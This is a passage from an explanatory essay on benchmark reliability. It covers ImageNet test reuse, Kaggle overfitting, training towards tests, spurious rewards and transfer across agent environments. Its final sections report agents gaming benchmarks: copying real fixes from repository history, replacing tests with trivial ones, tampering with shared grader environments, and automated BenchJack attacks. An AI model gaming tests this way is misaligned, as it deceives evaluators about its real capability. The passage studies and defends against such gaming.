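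Recht and colleagues used new photographs but kept the categories, the source and the instructions to workers. Their test could therefore show whether models had scored well through luck or by fitting to particular pictures, but not whether the models' skill worked only on web photographs. This makes their result compatible with the near-zero slopes that Fang and colleagues found.

### Why every score fell

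If reuse did little harm, something else must have caused most of the drop of 11 to 14 points. Recht and colleagues considered whether reuse had inflated the old scores, the new pictures were harder, or the sample of new pictures was unlucky. With 10,000 pictures, bad luck explains about one point at most. They could not rule out that reuse had inflated every network's old score by the same amount, since all the scores would then fall on the new pictures without changing the slope.

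"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes the drop in accuracy mainly to harder pictures, because small changes in how the pictures were chosen had large effects. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old images when the new test set used the ten pictures in each category that workers had selected most often. It was 11.8 points lower when the new pictures were matched to the old ones. Both sets came from the same pool and had correct labels.

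*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why matching had failed. With only about ten workers per picture, selection frequency is a noisy measurement. Suppose eight out of ten workers select a picture. If it comes from the old test set, which had already been filtered for clear examples, it is probably at least as easy as that result suggests. If it comes from the unfiltered pool, where poor examples are common, chance more likely raised its score, and another ten workers would tend to select it less often. Recht and colleagues had therefore matched old pictures with new ones that only seemed as good. This is another case of regressional Goodhart, this time in the work of the researchers checking the benchmark.

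In a simplified model of the process, with ten workers per picture and one illustrative setting for the pool's quality, the new set behaves as if 29% of its pictures had come straight from the unfiltered pool. More workers would reduce this share, but no finite number would reduce it to zero.

Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 workers about each picture. The workers selected the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, although the new images had scored slightly higher in the original measurements. Correcting for the bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point fall unexplained. If reuse inflated all the scores equally, it probably added no more than about 5 points. Other small differences between the two sets may explain some or all of those 3.6 points.

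### Contests with a second, secret test

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, offers a cleaner comparison. It normally splits each test set at random into public and private parts. Contestants see their public scores during the contest, and the private scores decide the winner at the end. Because the split is random, any difference in difficulty between the two parts is due to chance.

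*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared public and private scores in 120 contests. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the two scores rose together almost one for one. The organisers of the other contest confirmed that their public-private split had not been properly random.

In a speech recognition contest, reusing the test set did far less harm than the worst case allows. Contestants made 24,263 submissions against a public test of 3,171 items. Here √(k/n) is 2.8, so the worst-case formula guarantees nothing. Yet the top tenth of submissions scored about a point higher on the private test than on the public one.

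Some overfitting occurred. Statistically significant gaps were more common than chance would explain, especially among the best submissions. But with very large tests even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and the gaps were typically smaller than one point of accuracy.

Two contests with larger gaps are more relevant to agent benchmarks. One had a public test of 90 items. The other had a test of about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people, so the test had far fewer independent examples than recordings. An agent benchmark of a hundred bugs from a handful of software projects has the same weakness.

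Fregonara and colleagues overfitted to the test on purpose. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language datasets, trying 30 random combinations of training settings at a time. They picked the best combination in each batch either by its score on separate data or by its score on the test itself, and compared the results. Choosing on the test raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, and by up to 2.8 points on a language task with much less data. When they tried the winning CIFAR-10 models on independent photographs, the advantage was indistinguishable from noise.

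The extra points were worthless, but they were spread so evenly across the networks that the top network stayed the same on all five datasets and only two pairs of neighbours in the ranking changed places. When only one network got this treatment, the comparison was unfair, and 18 of the 40 networks tested this way moved up. Trying thirty random combinations is also a mild form of climbing, and Fregonara and colleagues accept that a search that learns from earlier scores could overfit more.

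### Why the damage stayed small

Reusing the test set may have done little harm partly because the networks were so alike. A thousand copies of one network all get the same score, so choosing the best of them gains nothing from luck, and choosing among networks that make mostly the same mistakes gains little. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that image classifiers are highly similar, and that this similarity makes a test set last longer both in theory and in experiments. Similar networks still leave room for real progress, since two that agree on 85% of images can differ by 15 points in accuracy. Nobody had planned this protection, and the paper leaves open why the networks are so similar.

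The number of possible answers also matters. Learning that a guess was wrong reveals the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but rules out only one of 1,000 categories. Feldman and colleagues prove that with m possible answers the worst-case error is at most about the larger of √(k·ln n/(mn)) and k/n, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. For ImageNet and 1,000 networks, this reduces the worst-case error from 14 points to about 2. The bound is no help for a benchmark of 500 tasks, because k/n is then 2, or 200 points.

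Researchers may also have limited overfitting to the test set by ignoring most of their results. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. They observed that researchers who react mainly to clear improvements on the best score behave almost as if they were using such a leaderboard.

Bertran and colleagues use a version with simpler mathematics, in which a developer submits 50 networks and learns only whether each one beat the best so far. The process stops after seven records. The first network is automatically a record, so the other six records can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions, which allows about 14 million possible histories. The developer's choices depend only on this history, the training data and chance events unrelated to the test, so each history leads to one particular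 seventh record-holder. In principle, one could list all 14 million of these networks before anyone looked at the test. The formula for models fixed in advance therefore applies, with k equal to 14 million. For a test of 5,000 items, and with a small allowance for checking all seven records at once, the error is at most 4.7 points. The error is limited because the developer, despite responding to the test throughout, learned too little from it to fit its details.

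Bertran and colleagues tried this with AI agents that built models for eight tasks, including ImageNet. Agents told only "better" or "not better" did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. In another experiment, one agent used test scores to search for a good model, and a second agent received only the training data and a summary of the first agent's method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). By the team's criterion, the second agent matched the first in 38 of 41 cases. The team infers that successful methods are short recipes of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule. A recipe that short cannot record the peculiarities of thousands of test items.

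The protection failed when agents were given the individual test items and told to maximise the score at all costs. Agents then trained on those items, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the score was more than 10% better than on data they had not seen. None of these 38 advantages remained after the summary, even with 128 tokens. The experiment supports the explanation, and it also shows that the protection depends heavily on keeping test items out of training.

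Detailed feedback can weaken the protection even when the test items stay hidden. When a benchmark scores models on several criteria, many more submissions can be the best at something. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the number of test items needed to keep the best scores accurate can then grow like √k instead of ln k, and that about ln k criteria are enough for this to happen.

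They also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using stored results. They created thousands of programs that sent each question to one of two existing models at random, kept the ones that looked good, and combined them by majority vote. When the leaderboard announced only new records in the overall score, the combined program ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials on average. When the leaderboard also showed results by task for every program that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the average was 95.2%. The combined program never ranked first on the fresh questions.

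On one benchmark, ignoring improvements of half a point or less cut the rate of false winners from 56% to 8.4% when only the overall score was visible, but the rate was still 66.8% when results by task were visible. Allouah and Duchi say that nobody knows how often ordinary development comes close to such an attack. But a developer who reads the record of each failed task gets much more information than the Ladder would allow.

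### What remains unexplained

These explanations concern whether a test score is accurate, not why a network trained on 1.2 million photographs should recognise anything in a new one. In 2017 Zhang and others showed that standard image networks can learn a training set perfectly even when its labels are random. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the networks must have memorised the pictures. Fregonara and colleagues trained networks directly on test images and saw the same ability, with every network reaching 100% accuracy.

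The same design can therefore learn to recognise dogs or just memorise a list, and we can't predict which by counting the possible networks. If each of AlexNet's 60 million parameters could take only two values, putting the number of possible networks into the formula for models fixed in advance, with n equal to 1.2 million, would give an error of about 416 points, which guarantees nothing. Real parameters can take many more values, which makes the error even larger. In practice, networks that learn from correct labels usually do well on similar photographs, but this formula doesn't explain why.

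Researchers manage without such a theory by testing each network afterwards. Recht (2026), in *Benchmarking Culture*, writes that nobody can formally prove that a model will work on new examples, and that machine learning has "no foundation beyond evaluation". This approach is reasonable as long as the test stays sound, but most of the reasons for thinking that ImageNet's did came after the fact. In 2019, Recht and colleagues had little evidence to favor the Ladder explanation over the idea that researchers were choosing from a limited range of models. Later work has made several explanations plausible without showing how much each contributed.

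Hardt, whose recent book covers this research, says the field avoided harm from its methods "mostly by sheer luck" and may not do so again. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, so nobody outside the developer can tell how closely a model's training resembled the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them. Rankings have also become less stable because many benchmarks now combine scores from many tasks. In some of these benchmarks, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

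We therefore can't tell from ImageNet's record when the method will stop working. Scores on the old photographs would have kept rising whether or not the networks were improving, and researchers could tell which was happening only after Recht and colleagues had collected 10,000 new photographs.

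## What training towards a test teaches a model

Every ImageNet team could use the same training photographs, which came from the same sources as the test images, so a better score mostly meant a network had learned more from the same examples. Agent developers, by contrast, choose their own training material and can select it with a benchmark in mind. Their scores can rise because a model learns better or because its training looks more like the test.

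### How developers train agents

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The text covers most subjects that people write about, so developers don't have to decide which skills to teach. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Developers call a task, together with its tools and its grader, an environment.

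One common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns a reward Rᵢ, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose an agent tries to repair the calendar bug eight times and passes the tests twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every action in the two successful attempts and lowers the probability of every action in the other six. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them.

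The reward depends only on the final result, so a pointless step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that fixed the bug. The agent learns to repeat whatever tends to come before a passing grade in the environments its developers supply.

Training environments are slow to build. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds them, in which one engineer spends a week on each environment to correct a single failure seen in a leading model. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a set of 1,535 training tasks for agents. Its makers compared every task with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for copied passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. This kind of check can catch a leaked test question, but a training task can pass it and still share the test's format, tools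 and typical difficulties.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who helped make AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, made the best-known argument that training towards a test misleads people. He made it in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

Sutskever observed that the models of that time did very well on hard tests, but that their economic impact seemed "dramatically behind". He also said they failed in odd ways. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user pointed out the second. He gave no figures for how often this happened.

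The rest is inference, and he presented most of it that way. One possible explanation, which he called whimsical, was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other was that developers want good scores on release day, so they take inspiration from the tests when they decide what to train on. He thought they did this inadvertently, and he knew about the companies' teams that build training environments only second-hand ("from what I hear"). Patel replied that the human researchers are doing the real reward hacking.

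Training inspired by tests can't by itself explain the gap. If skills carried over easily, practice on test-like tasks would help with other work too. Sutskever's argument also depends on his claim that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called "super obvious". He illustrated it with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but even more so.

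The comparison is a weak argument because the students differ in talent as well as in practice. Anyone who does really well after 100 hours is probably unusually talented, and would probably still be talented after 10,000. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, and Sutskever answered that some people just have "it". Patel also suggested that pretraining might already give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice in everything.

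Sutskever argued more persuasively that people have a better general method of learning. Evolution may have prepared us to see and move, which would help explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them in the same way, and people learn those quickly and reliably too. He said he had opinions about what the method was but could not discuss them.

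### The case for more practice

Patel saw two ways to respond to narrow skills. Developers could keep adding environments until the environments cover good judgement as well as contest problems, or look for a training method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve in others.

Some developers expect training on narrow tasks to produce general skill. Reed reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, answered Patel's doubts in another interview by comparing reinforcement learning with the pretraining of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and could then attempt tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. If reinforcement learning develops the same way, a large and varied collection of environments may teach general skill, even if each one teaches something narrow. According to Reed, Mechanize appears to agree.

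Adding environments could also work even if models gained no general skill. If developers trained models on nearly everything people want done, few tasks would be unfamiliar, so poor generalisation would matter much less.

Reed doubts both versions because he thinks the practice material doesn't exist. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work step by step. Programming is the main exception, since published code is the work itself. For other jobs, he says, training a model on text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Better learning methods would not make up for the missing material.

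Reed also doubts that developers can simulate the missing practice. A simulator needs a way to tell good work from bad, and for many products only customers can provide that, by choosing whether to buy. There is no data on their choices until someone offers them the product. He expects AI companies to collect this data slowly, by putting models to work throughout the economy. A company that improved its models only against its own tests would raise their scores without much gain in useful skill.

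Reed admits that part of this is guesswork, and also assumes much of what the argument needs to prove. If practice at programming made a model better at planning or negotiation, the lack of negotiation records would matter less. Reed thinks such practice doesn't help, because companies would have shown it by now if it did, but experiments on transfer are better evidence.

### Practising the kind of question on the test

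In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied training that uses knowledge of a test without using its questions. They don't regard this as cheating. From late 2023 onwards, developers described several practices of this kind, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing the mixture of training text by its effect on benchmark scores.

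"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When pretrained with the same amount of computing power, models trained after November 2023 scored 7.3 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. After every model had trained further on the same 100,000 or so multiple-choice questions from other tests and 600,000 mathematics problems, the newer models led by only 0.5 points on each test, which was not statistically significant. That was about 7% of their original lead on MMLU and 3% on GSM8K.

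They also produced the same kind of lead on purpose. When they gave only some of the older models the extra practice, those models led the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving all the older models the extra practice removed the difference.

The newer models apparently lead because they have become better at multiple-choice questions, and probably not because they memorised the answers. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are normally scored by which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text, and newer models had no significant lead when scored this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. A model that had memorised the answers should have done better in both formats.

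This result doesn't cover progress from larger training runs, because the comparison holds computing power fixed. Models with more pretraining still scored higher after all the models had been given practice. The practice also helps users, who get better answers to school mathematics problems from a newer model without training it further. But the newer models' higher scores gave little reason to think that developers had found a better way to pretrain models.

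*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes experiments in which models practised on material even closer to the test: reworded or equivalent versions of benchmark questions. On MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose by up to 22 points, while the score on a similar test stayed flat. Models also improved on MuSR questions that had no equivalent in their training, so they had learned something about this kind of question, not just particular answers. Gains on MBPP, a set of programming exercises, did extend to HumanEval, another programming test.

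### When random rewards raise the score

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and varied what earned a reward. Before this training, the model correctly answered 49.4% of the questions in MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| What earned a reward in training | Rise on MATH-500 |
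|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| The toss of a coin | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the rise that correct rewards did. The effect depended heavily on the model, and Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

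Shao and colleagues explain the gains partly by the Qwen model's existing habit of working through problems in Python code, which it often did even though it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for other answers. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were useless.

The training method GRPO can strengthen a model's habits even when rewards are random and so don't indicate whether those habits are useful. GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability, in proportion to that probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 80% can gain up to 16 percentage points, while a token with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.2. Random rewards push probabilities both up and down, and the effects would roughly cancel out without the limit. With it, the updates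 favour what the model already does often.

Writing code more often doesn't seem to explain the whole gain. If the share of answers with code had risen from 65% to 90%, and answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, the total score would have risen by about 8 points. Even at 100%, it would have risen by only 11.5 points, about half the gain the coin tosses produced.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer contamination as another explanation. They gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, often without seeing the full question. The figures for a Llama model were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems from LiveMathBench, which appeared after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. The model had evidently seen many MATH-500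 problems in pretraining, so random training might only have made it more likely to recall the answers.

To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. They conclude that contamination is the main cause. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the new problems were long sums, which also need a different kind of reasoning from competition problems. Writing code that can't be run may help the model organise its work on a competition problem without helping it with a long sum.

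Part of the rise may also come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen model did much worse when they put questions into the standard chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training came from the model adapting to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including "Spurious Rewards", with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies.

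Later work has not settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the contamination account, having found only a marginal gain on LiveMathBench, where models improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes models trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, which suggests that the instruction can bring out useful behaviour for random updates to reinforce. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) takes the conflicting findings as a sign that researchers understand little about this kind of training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) also calls the question open, because the studies used different prompts, settings and models, and some found gains outside the Qwen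 family.

The gains mostly disappeared on newer questions. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest held after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that rewards not based on correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points. They now write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### From mathematics to other subjects

Correct rewards can also improve a model in subjects it wasn't trained on. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models trained to reason. Most that did well in mathematics had not improved similarly in other areas, and the training method predicted whether the improvement carried over better than the model's size or make did.

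They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to copy correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received rewards for correct answers. Each figure below is an average over four tests.

| Tests | Before training | After copying solutions | After reinforcement learning |
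|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and code | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The table gives 51.0, the average of the paper's four scores, where the paper prints 60.0.) With reinforcement learning, the retained gain was 0.80 on other reasoning tasks and 0.29 on other tasks. With copying, it was 0.69 on other reasoning tasks and −1.11 on other tasks, so the model lost more on those other tasks than it had gained in mathematics.

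Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage than copying another model's writing because it changes the model less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of things the model already writes, while copying pulls it towards the other model's way of writing. Their measurements of the models' internal states and word choices fit this explanation.

The figure of 0.80 is probably too high. Most of that gain comes from a planning test on which the model scored 10.7 before training and 65.4 afterwards. A starting score that low suggests that the untrained model often failed to answer in the expected form, which almost any training on questions and answers might correct. Without that test, the retained gain on other reasoning is about 0.36, which is still clear evidence that training on one subject can improve performance on others.

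### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Agents have to cope with new tools and rules as well as new questions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each agent in one of five simple environments and tested it in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine, TextCraft involves crafting items as in Minecraft, ALFWorld involves household chores, and BabyAI is a small grid world. The agents were Qwen models with 3 or 7 billion parameters.

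Liu, Guan and colleagues (*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, 2026) ran a similar experiment at Meta with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target). The table gives Xi's results for the larger Qwen model and Liu's for a Llama model first trained on example attempts from every environment except Sokoban.

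| Experiment | Trained on | Rise there | Average change elsewhere | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | WebShop | 57.9 | +4.8 | 0.08 |
| | SearchQA | 14.9 | +5.9 | 0.40 |
| | TextCraft | 47.3 | +6.7 | 0.14 |
| | ALFWorld | 65.4 | +3.1 | 0.05 |
| | BabyAI | 21.8 | −3.2 | −0.15 |
| Liu and colleagues | WebShop | 28.7 | −4.7 | −0.16 |
| | ALFWorld | 60.6 | −6.7 | −0.11 |
| | Sokoban | 35.7 | −3.7 | −0.10 |
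| | SciWorld | 20.2 | −2.2 | −0.11 |

Agents improved greatly in the environments they trained in and hardly at all in others. In Liu's experiment, performance fell in all 12 cases where a model trained in one environment was tested in another. Some of the decline was forgetting, since the model had just studied examples from three of the four environments.

Skills carried over very well within one environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. If they had tested it only on new and harder shopping tasks, they would have seen strong generalisation.

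Individual attempts show some of what the agents learned. The agent trained on SearchQA gained 18.5 points on WebShop because it had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. The agent trained on BabyAI saw its WebShop score fall from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list.

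Training in several environments worked better. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 of an agent trained only there, and lost almost nothing on WebShop. Training on all five environments together also gave good results on all five. These results support training agents on every task people need. They are weaker evidence that variety produces general skill, because the agents had practised in the environments where they did well. Agents trained in two environments had mixed results in the other three. For example, training on BabyAI after TextCraft cut the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

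Liu and colleagues looked for properties that make an environment good for training. Realism didn't seem to matter, since training on the Sokoban puzzle preserved other skills better than training on the household chores in ALFWorld. Training did less harm when the environment gave the agent more text to sort through and required longer plans. The team tested the effect of text by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read. Success in other environments was then 6% to 43% higher than after ordinary training. But for the model in the table, eight of the nine scores were still lower than before training.

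Liu and colleagues call their evidence for these properties indicative rather than conclusive because they used only four environments. Both experiments used small models and far fewer environments than a large developer can build. They are good evidence that narrow training can produce narrow agents, but they don't show whether training on thousands of varied environments would do the same.

### Predicting what will carry over

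The error formulas that apply to ImageNet assume that new examples come from the same source as the test. Shopping tasks and household chores come from different sources, so the formulas can't predict whether an agent that has learned to shop will be better at chores. No established theory predicts this for language models.

Researchers' rules of thumb conflict. Similar tasks should help each other, as SearchQA helped with WebShop, but Liu and colleagues found that similarity of text was not a main factor. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserves other skills, but Liu's agents lost skills through it. Results conflicted even for the same pair of environments: training on WebShop raised the ALFWorld score by 9.9 points in Xi's smaller Qwen model, but lowered it by 2.4 points in the larger one and by 4.9 points in Liu's Llama model.

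Past results may not predict what more training will do, either. A commenter on Reed's post points to "grokking", in which a network that does poorly on new examples suddenly does well on them after much longer training. If something similar happens with a large enough variety of environments, today's small experiments would miss it. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it would be.

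Developers therefore have to measure transfer case by case and choose the second test with care. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, shows one way to do this. Each group of tasks has five for training and five for testing, all set in the same simulated business. Each training task teaches some of the rules, and the test tasks combine those rules in new ways. If the training tasks demonstrated the whole procedure, an agent could improve its score just by copying a template. If they had nothing in common with the test, a flat score wouldn't show that the agent couldn't learn, because it would have had nothing useful to carry over.

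## How agents get high scores without doing the task

Narrow training at least teaches an agent the tasks it covers. But an agent can often access parts of the test itself, which lets it raise its score without getting better at the task. Networks tested on ImageNet couldn't do this because they only returned labels.

The agent repairing the calendar bug has far more freedom. It can look through the files on its machine, run commands, write new programs and perhaps go online. It also hands in a program, which the grader has to run to test. If the tests run on the machine where the agent has been working, anything the agent left there may affect the result. *Background*, a page by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, likewise says that an agent that can run code has many more unintended ways to solve a task.

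Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. Reinforcement learning can teach this by accident because it makes every action in a passing attempt more likely. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a case at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend of training, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of bug fixing, jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump. The agent had been finding the real fixes in the projects' stored history. A developer who was trying to improve only the SWE-Bench Pro score would have kept the new model.

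### Flaws in the tests

Most known cases of reward hacking depend on a flaw in the benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns the known flaws into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist covers task validity (whether passing a task requires the skill being tested), outcome validity (whether the grading is right) and reporting (what benchmark makers disclose). Of ten widely used benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

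The do-nothing program that Kang described scored 38% on the airline tasks in TAU-bench by passing the ones that were deliberately impossible. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, an agent could replace the tests with trivial ones and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its random tests changed the numbers in the input but never its shape.

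Benchmark flaws can also lower scores. In the web-browser part of OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. As a result, the best open-source agent's score was 28 points too low.

Zhu and colleagues also used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications through known security weaknesses. For one kind of attack, the grader checked whether a certain command appeared in a log, but not whether it had run. This overstated success by 32.5 points. For another kind, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the team suspected a bug. They found a shortcut, and closing it lowered success rates by 10 points.

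A person has to work through a checklist again for every new benchmark and every revision. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system built at Berkeley that uses a coding agent to automate the search for flaws. BenchJack reads a benchmark's code and finds where the grader handles material that the tested agent can change. It lists the flaws, then writes an attack meant to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The attack has to start the benchmark in the normal way and use only information and actions available to a model during a test.

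The team sorted the flaws into eight classes. The last column counts the benchmarks in which each class was a main reason the attack worked. Some benchmarks had two main reasons.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Code execution | The grader runs commands that the agent supplied | 2 |
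| Manipulated AI judge | Text in the answer influences the model that grades it | 0 |
| Weak text matching | Wrong answers pass if they contain the right words | 1 |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | 1 |
| Untrustworthy evidence | The grader relies on results that the agent can alter | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires | 0 |

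Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten popular benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total. It reported 219 flaws, and its attacks got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. Only AgentBench stayed below 90%, because its tasks vary so much. The scores are stronger evidence than the number of flaws, because the attacks were run, while some of the flaws may not be exploitable on their own.

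Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task caused nearly all the score inflation. For example, SWE-bench Verified ran its tests in an environment that the agent's submission could modify, so a submission could change the reported result of every test. Checking each of the 500 tasks separately for mistakes would not have revealed this flaw.

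### Closing the holes

Patching a benchmark against known attacks can leave it open to new ones. Wang and colleagues gave each attack to a second coding agent and told it to patch the benchmark. Almost all of the original attacks then failed. But when BenchJack searched the patched benchmarks for new attacks, only four had less than half their original share of hackable tasks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained highly vulnerable.

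The four benchmarks that improved already kept the agent well separated from the grader. In some of the others, the agent and grader ran in the same process, so the agent could find another way around each patch. Wang and colleagues describe such flaws as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone".

They then alternated attacks and patches for three rounds on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four better-designed benchmarks. The share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

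Zero here means that BenchJack could no longer find an attack. The repair loop is a kind of hill-climbing, with BenchJack as the test. Its result may be too favourable because the defender fixed what BenchJack found, and BenchJack was then used to measure the improvement. An attacker that had played no part in the repairs would give a fairer figure. Still, a benchmark that has survived three rounds is clearly harder to cheat than one that nobody has attacked.

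Benchmark makers can also keep the agent and the grader separate from the start. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a test in which an agent tries to improve on published machine learning methods without access to the held-out test data. A second agent calculates the score with standard code instead of code the first agent wrote, and a third checks the record of each run for signs of gaming. The makers chose this design after trial runs with researchers' original code exposed several shortcuts.

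Agents often need the same access that lets them cheat, so restricting it can interfere with legitimate work. Adams and colleagues tried blocking GitHub, the site where the projects' fixes are published, but other parts of the test needed it to install software. When they also added an instruction not to copy existing solutions, the model cheated less often but did not stop.

In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI says it now runs coding tests entirely offline but lets agents in its security tests install software and visit approved sites. It also recommends adding hidden tests and failing any run that breaks the stated rules. Those rules can be too strict. For example, CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench had told agents not to look up additional details, although human security researchers routinely download a program's source code and study it.

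### Do agents use these openings?

BenchJack's results show that agents could cheat, but not whether they normally do. BenchJack read the grading code in advance and looked for a way to cheat, whereas a model in an ordinary test is asked to fix a bug and may never see the grader. A benchmark that BenchJack can beat completely may therefore still give accurate scores if the agents taking it do the work. Checking whether they do requires reading the records of real runs.

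CAISI searched the records of its own past tests for cheating, and Hamin and Edelman published the results in November 2025. There were too many records for people to read, so CAISI used AI reviewers, as its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains. Each reviewer received the record, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what should and shouldn't count. It rated its confidence in each finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept the findings with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently succeeded.

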